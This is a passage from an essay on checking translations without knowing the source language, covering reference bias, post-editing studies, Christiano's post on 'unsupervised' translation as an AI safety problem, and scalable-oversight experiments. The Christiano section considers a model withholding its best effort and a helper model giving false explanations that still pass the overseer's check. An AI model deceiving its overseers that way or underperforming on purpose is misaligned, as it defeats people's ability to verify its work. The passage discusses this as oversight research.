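This shows that someone who can't read the source can still have something to compare a translation with. The judges compared one English text with another, which takes only good English and care. The procedure as a whole still required knowledge of the source, but the judges didn't need it themselves because the agency's translators had used theirs to write the reference.

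The judges depended entirely on the reference. In the story about the Indian rains, another professional mistakenly wrote centimetres instead of millimetres. If the reference had contained that error, the judges would have had reason to reject every student who wrote the correct unit. In the Russian study, the judge who used only a reference disagreed with the bilinguals who could read the source on roughly a quarter of the sentences.

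An accurate reference can still mislead judges, who may favour translations that resemble it. Toral found signs of this in the 2019 contest. The organisers had two human translations from German to English, and used one as the reference while evaluators scored the other alongside the programs' output. Facebook's program scored about as well as the human translation, so it appeared to have reached human quality. The reference was much closer in wording to the program's output (a BLEU score of 36) than to the other human translation (22). When Toral's translators compared all the versions with the German, they preferred that other human translation to both the program's output and the reference. Toral concluded that the reference had probably biased the result, though he notes that earlier research disagreed about whether such a bias exists.

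Checking against a reference translation is useful for research but rarely for anyone who needs a translation, since a person who already has a trusted one can use it. Schwartz had no reference translation for Besacier's article, because the edited version was the only English translation, and so needed a bilingual judge.

Koehn saw an advantage in splitting the work between editors and judges. Someone who rates the adequacy of a garbled sentence has to decide both what it means and whether that meaning is correct. In his experiment, the student editor decided what the sentence meant by rewriting it, and the judge decided whether the result was correct. The editing can be done without the source, though not always well, but the judging requires the source or a substitute for it.

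### The expert as a counterexample

The editor in Besacier's article knew no French and had no reference translation, but was almost always right about the segments labelled "confident". If that counts as checking, a person can check a translation without understanding the source.

One reply is that translators need subject knowledge too. Koehn divides a professional translator's skills into language skills and knowledge of the subject, and remarks that the two may be hard to find in one person. On this view, the editor had one of the two, and the editor's success is consistent with the conclusion that checking a translation takes some of the knowledge needed to make it.

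But translators use almost everything they know, so if any helpful knowledge counts as translator's knowledge, no result could refute the argument. To make it testable, its defenders have to specify what knowledge a checker needs. The obvious candidate is an understanding of the source language, but the expert succeeded without it, which counts against the argument.

The editor's confidence was usually justified, but it did not verify the translations. Schwartz acknowledges that an editor who does not know the source language cannot guarantee a translation's accuracy, and that a high rate of confidence is worth reporting only if the translations turn out to be good. The bilingual judge, not the editor, showed that they were. The editor had as much reason to trust the sentence that was missing a clause as the correct sentences around it.

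Whether this reply succeeds depends on what "checking" means. The expert checked the article well if checking means following any procedure that usually gives the right answer, but could not check it at all if checking means looking for a discrepancy where one would appear.

The editor also drew indirectly on some bilingual knowledge, because two of the three programs had learned from translations by people who knew both languages.

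### Translating when nobody is bilingual

All these studies relied on bilinguals, who had translated the texts that the programs learned from, written the references or judged the results. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), considers a case without bilinguals in *“Unsupervised” translation as a safety problem* (2020). He imagines a language model trained on a great deal of English and a great deal of Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*, but on no translations between them. The model becomes fluent in both and presumably "knows" what Klingon sentences mean. The difficulty is getting it to do its best to explain them to an English speaker.

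A common way to train language models is to have people compare two answers and reward the better one. Christiano points out that an English speaker has no basis for choosing between two explanations of a Klingon sentence. He also considers debate, a proposed method in which two models argue for different answers before a human judge. Suppose one claims that the Klingon word *qapla* means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". They could cite passages that contain the word, but each passage would be weak evidence, and the judge would need to understand the rest of it. A model might not be able to cite its evidence anyway, just as a Spanish speaker can't list the texts from which they learned a word.

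A reader objected that the title made bad translations sound dangerous. Christiano was using translation as an example of a wider difficulty, which he expects to become common as models acquire knowledge that no human has, so that hiring better-informed people would not help. The post-editing studies support one part of his case, that people can't reliably tell a right translation from a wrong one by reading it. They don't show whether a model would withhold its best effort.

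Because nobody can check the translations directly, Christiano suggests training a second model, the helper, to explain Klingon phrases in English, though he calls this a "vague hope". A person uses the explanations to guess the next word of a Klingon text, and the training rewards the helper when the guess is right, which anyone can check. Once the explanations are good enough, the person uses them to judge proposed translations.

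A commenter asked what would stop the helper from giving false explanations that still produced correct guesses. If the next word in a list of fruit is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could tell the person the word, or claim that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Christiano had already conceded that the scheme depends on favouring the right kind of helper from the start, and that he knew no credible way to do this in general. He was somewhat more hopeful about translation, where it might be enough to assume that the helper should mostly explain what words mean.

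Another commenter proposed having two models each write a complete English–Klingon dictionary and letting a judge decide which was more helpful with a randomly chosen passage. Christiano replied that this would be very expensive, and that a person with a Spanish–English dictionary is a mediocre translator. The Chinese Room's users had dictionary meanings and a grammatical analysis but still translated much worse than the bilingual translator, which supports his second point. The same commenter suggested asking the model to complete a sentence such as "The researchers analysed the phrase and concluded it roughly means". Christiano thought this would at best predict what human researchers would conclude about Klingon, not draw out the model's own knowledge.

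A model trained on language pairs that people can check, such as English and Chinese, might also carry good habits over to Klingon, including marking translations as uncertain. Nobody could confirm this for Klingon, but researchers could test the idea on a human language by treating it as if it had no bilinguals, then asking actual bilinguals to judge the translations.

In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) looked for a way to evaluate future translators of animal communication, such as whale calls, from the English output alone. There are no bilinguals to check such translations. Biologists often test what a call means by playing it to the animals and watching their reactions, but this can distress them. Paradise and colleagues print three fluent English versions of a text in Santali, a language of India, each on a quite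 different subject, and note that a reader without a reference can't tell which is faithful and which are invented.

One way to check a translation program without knowing the source language is to have it translate a text one segment at a time, so that it cannot invent a coherent story. A language model then compares the translated segments in their original order with the same segments shuffled, and picks the order that makes more sense. If the program is inventing everything, the original order should be picked only half the time. If it is picked more often, some of the source's meaning must have come through.

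A monolingual editor can test a translation for coherence, and here coherence is evidence of faithfulness because the evaluator knows one fact about the source, the order of its segments. The argument against monolingual checking is therefore too strong if it implies that reading the target text reveals nothing about its relation to the source.

Paradise and colleagues tested the method on 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with small Wikipedias, using 15 OpenAI models as translators and GPT-5 to judge order. GPT-4 provided reference scores by comparing each translation with the English version of the article. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.54 for individual articles and 0.96 when averaged for each translator. The correlation for translators was 0.78 in ten languages that GPT-5 invented to be unlike human ones. The reference scores were rough, since the English articles are not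 exact translations and a model did the scoring.

Like monolingual human evaluation, the method is thus much better at ranking translators than at judging one article. A missing "not" would seldom change which order of paragraphs makes most sense. Paradise and colleagues add that the test can score a good translation too low or a bad one too high. Even a perfect translation of cows repeating "I'm here. Where are you?" would score no better than chance, because the order hardly matters. A program that translated only the numbers at the start of numbered segments could get a perfect score, although anyone who read its output would notice that the rest was untranslated.

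Researchers can also measure how much help people need to judge what they could not judge alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) proposes experiments on tasks that specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current AI systems cannot. Researchers can then use the specialists' answers to check whether the help worked. In the paper's trial, people who consulted an unreliable chat assistant substantially outperformed both the assistant and their own unaided efforts. The tasks were exam questions and questions about long texts under a time limit, so the trial provides little evidence about translation, where the person may be unable to read the source text at all.

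A version with translation would use monolingual people as the non-specialists and bilinguals as the specialists. The Chinese Room experiment of 2009 had roughly this form, using a statistical translation program, and the study by Ki and colleagues is the closest recent equivalent.
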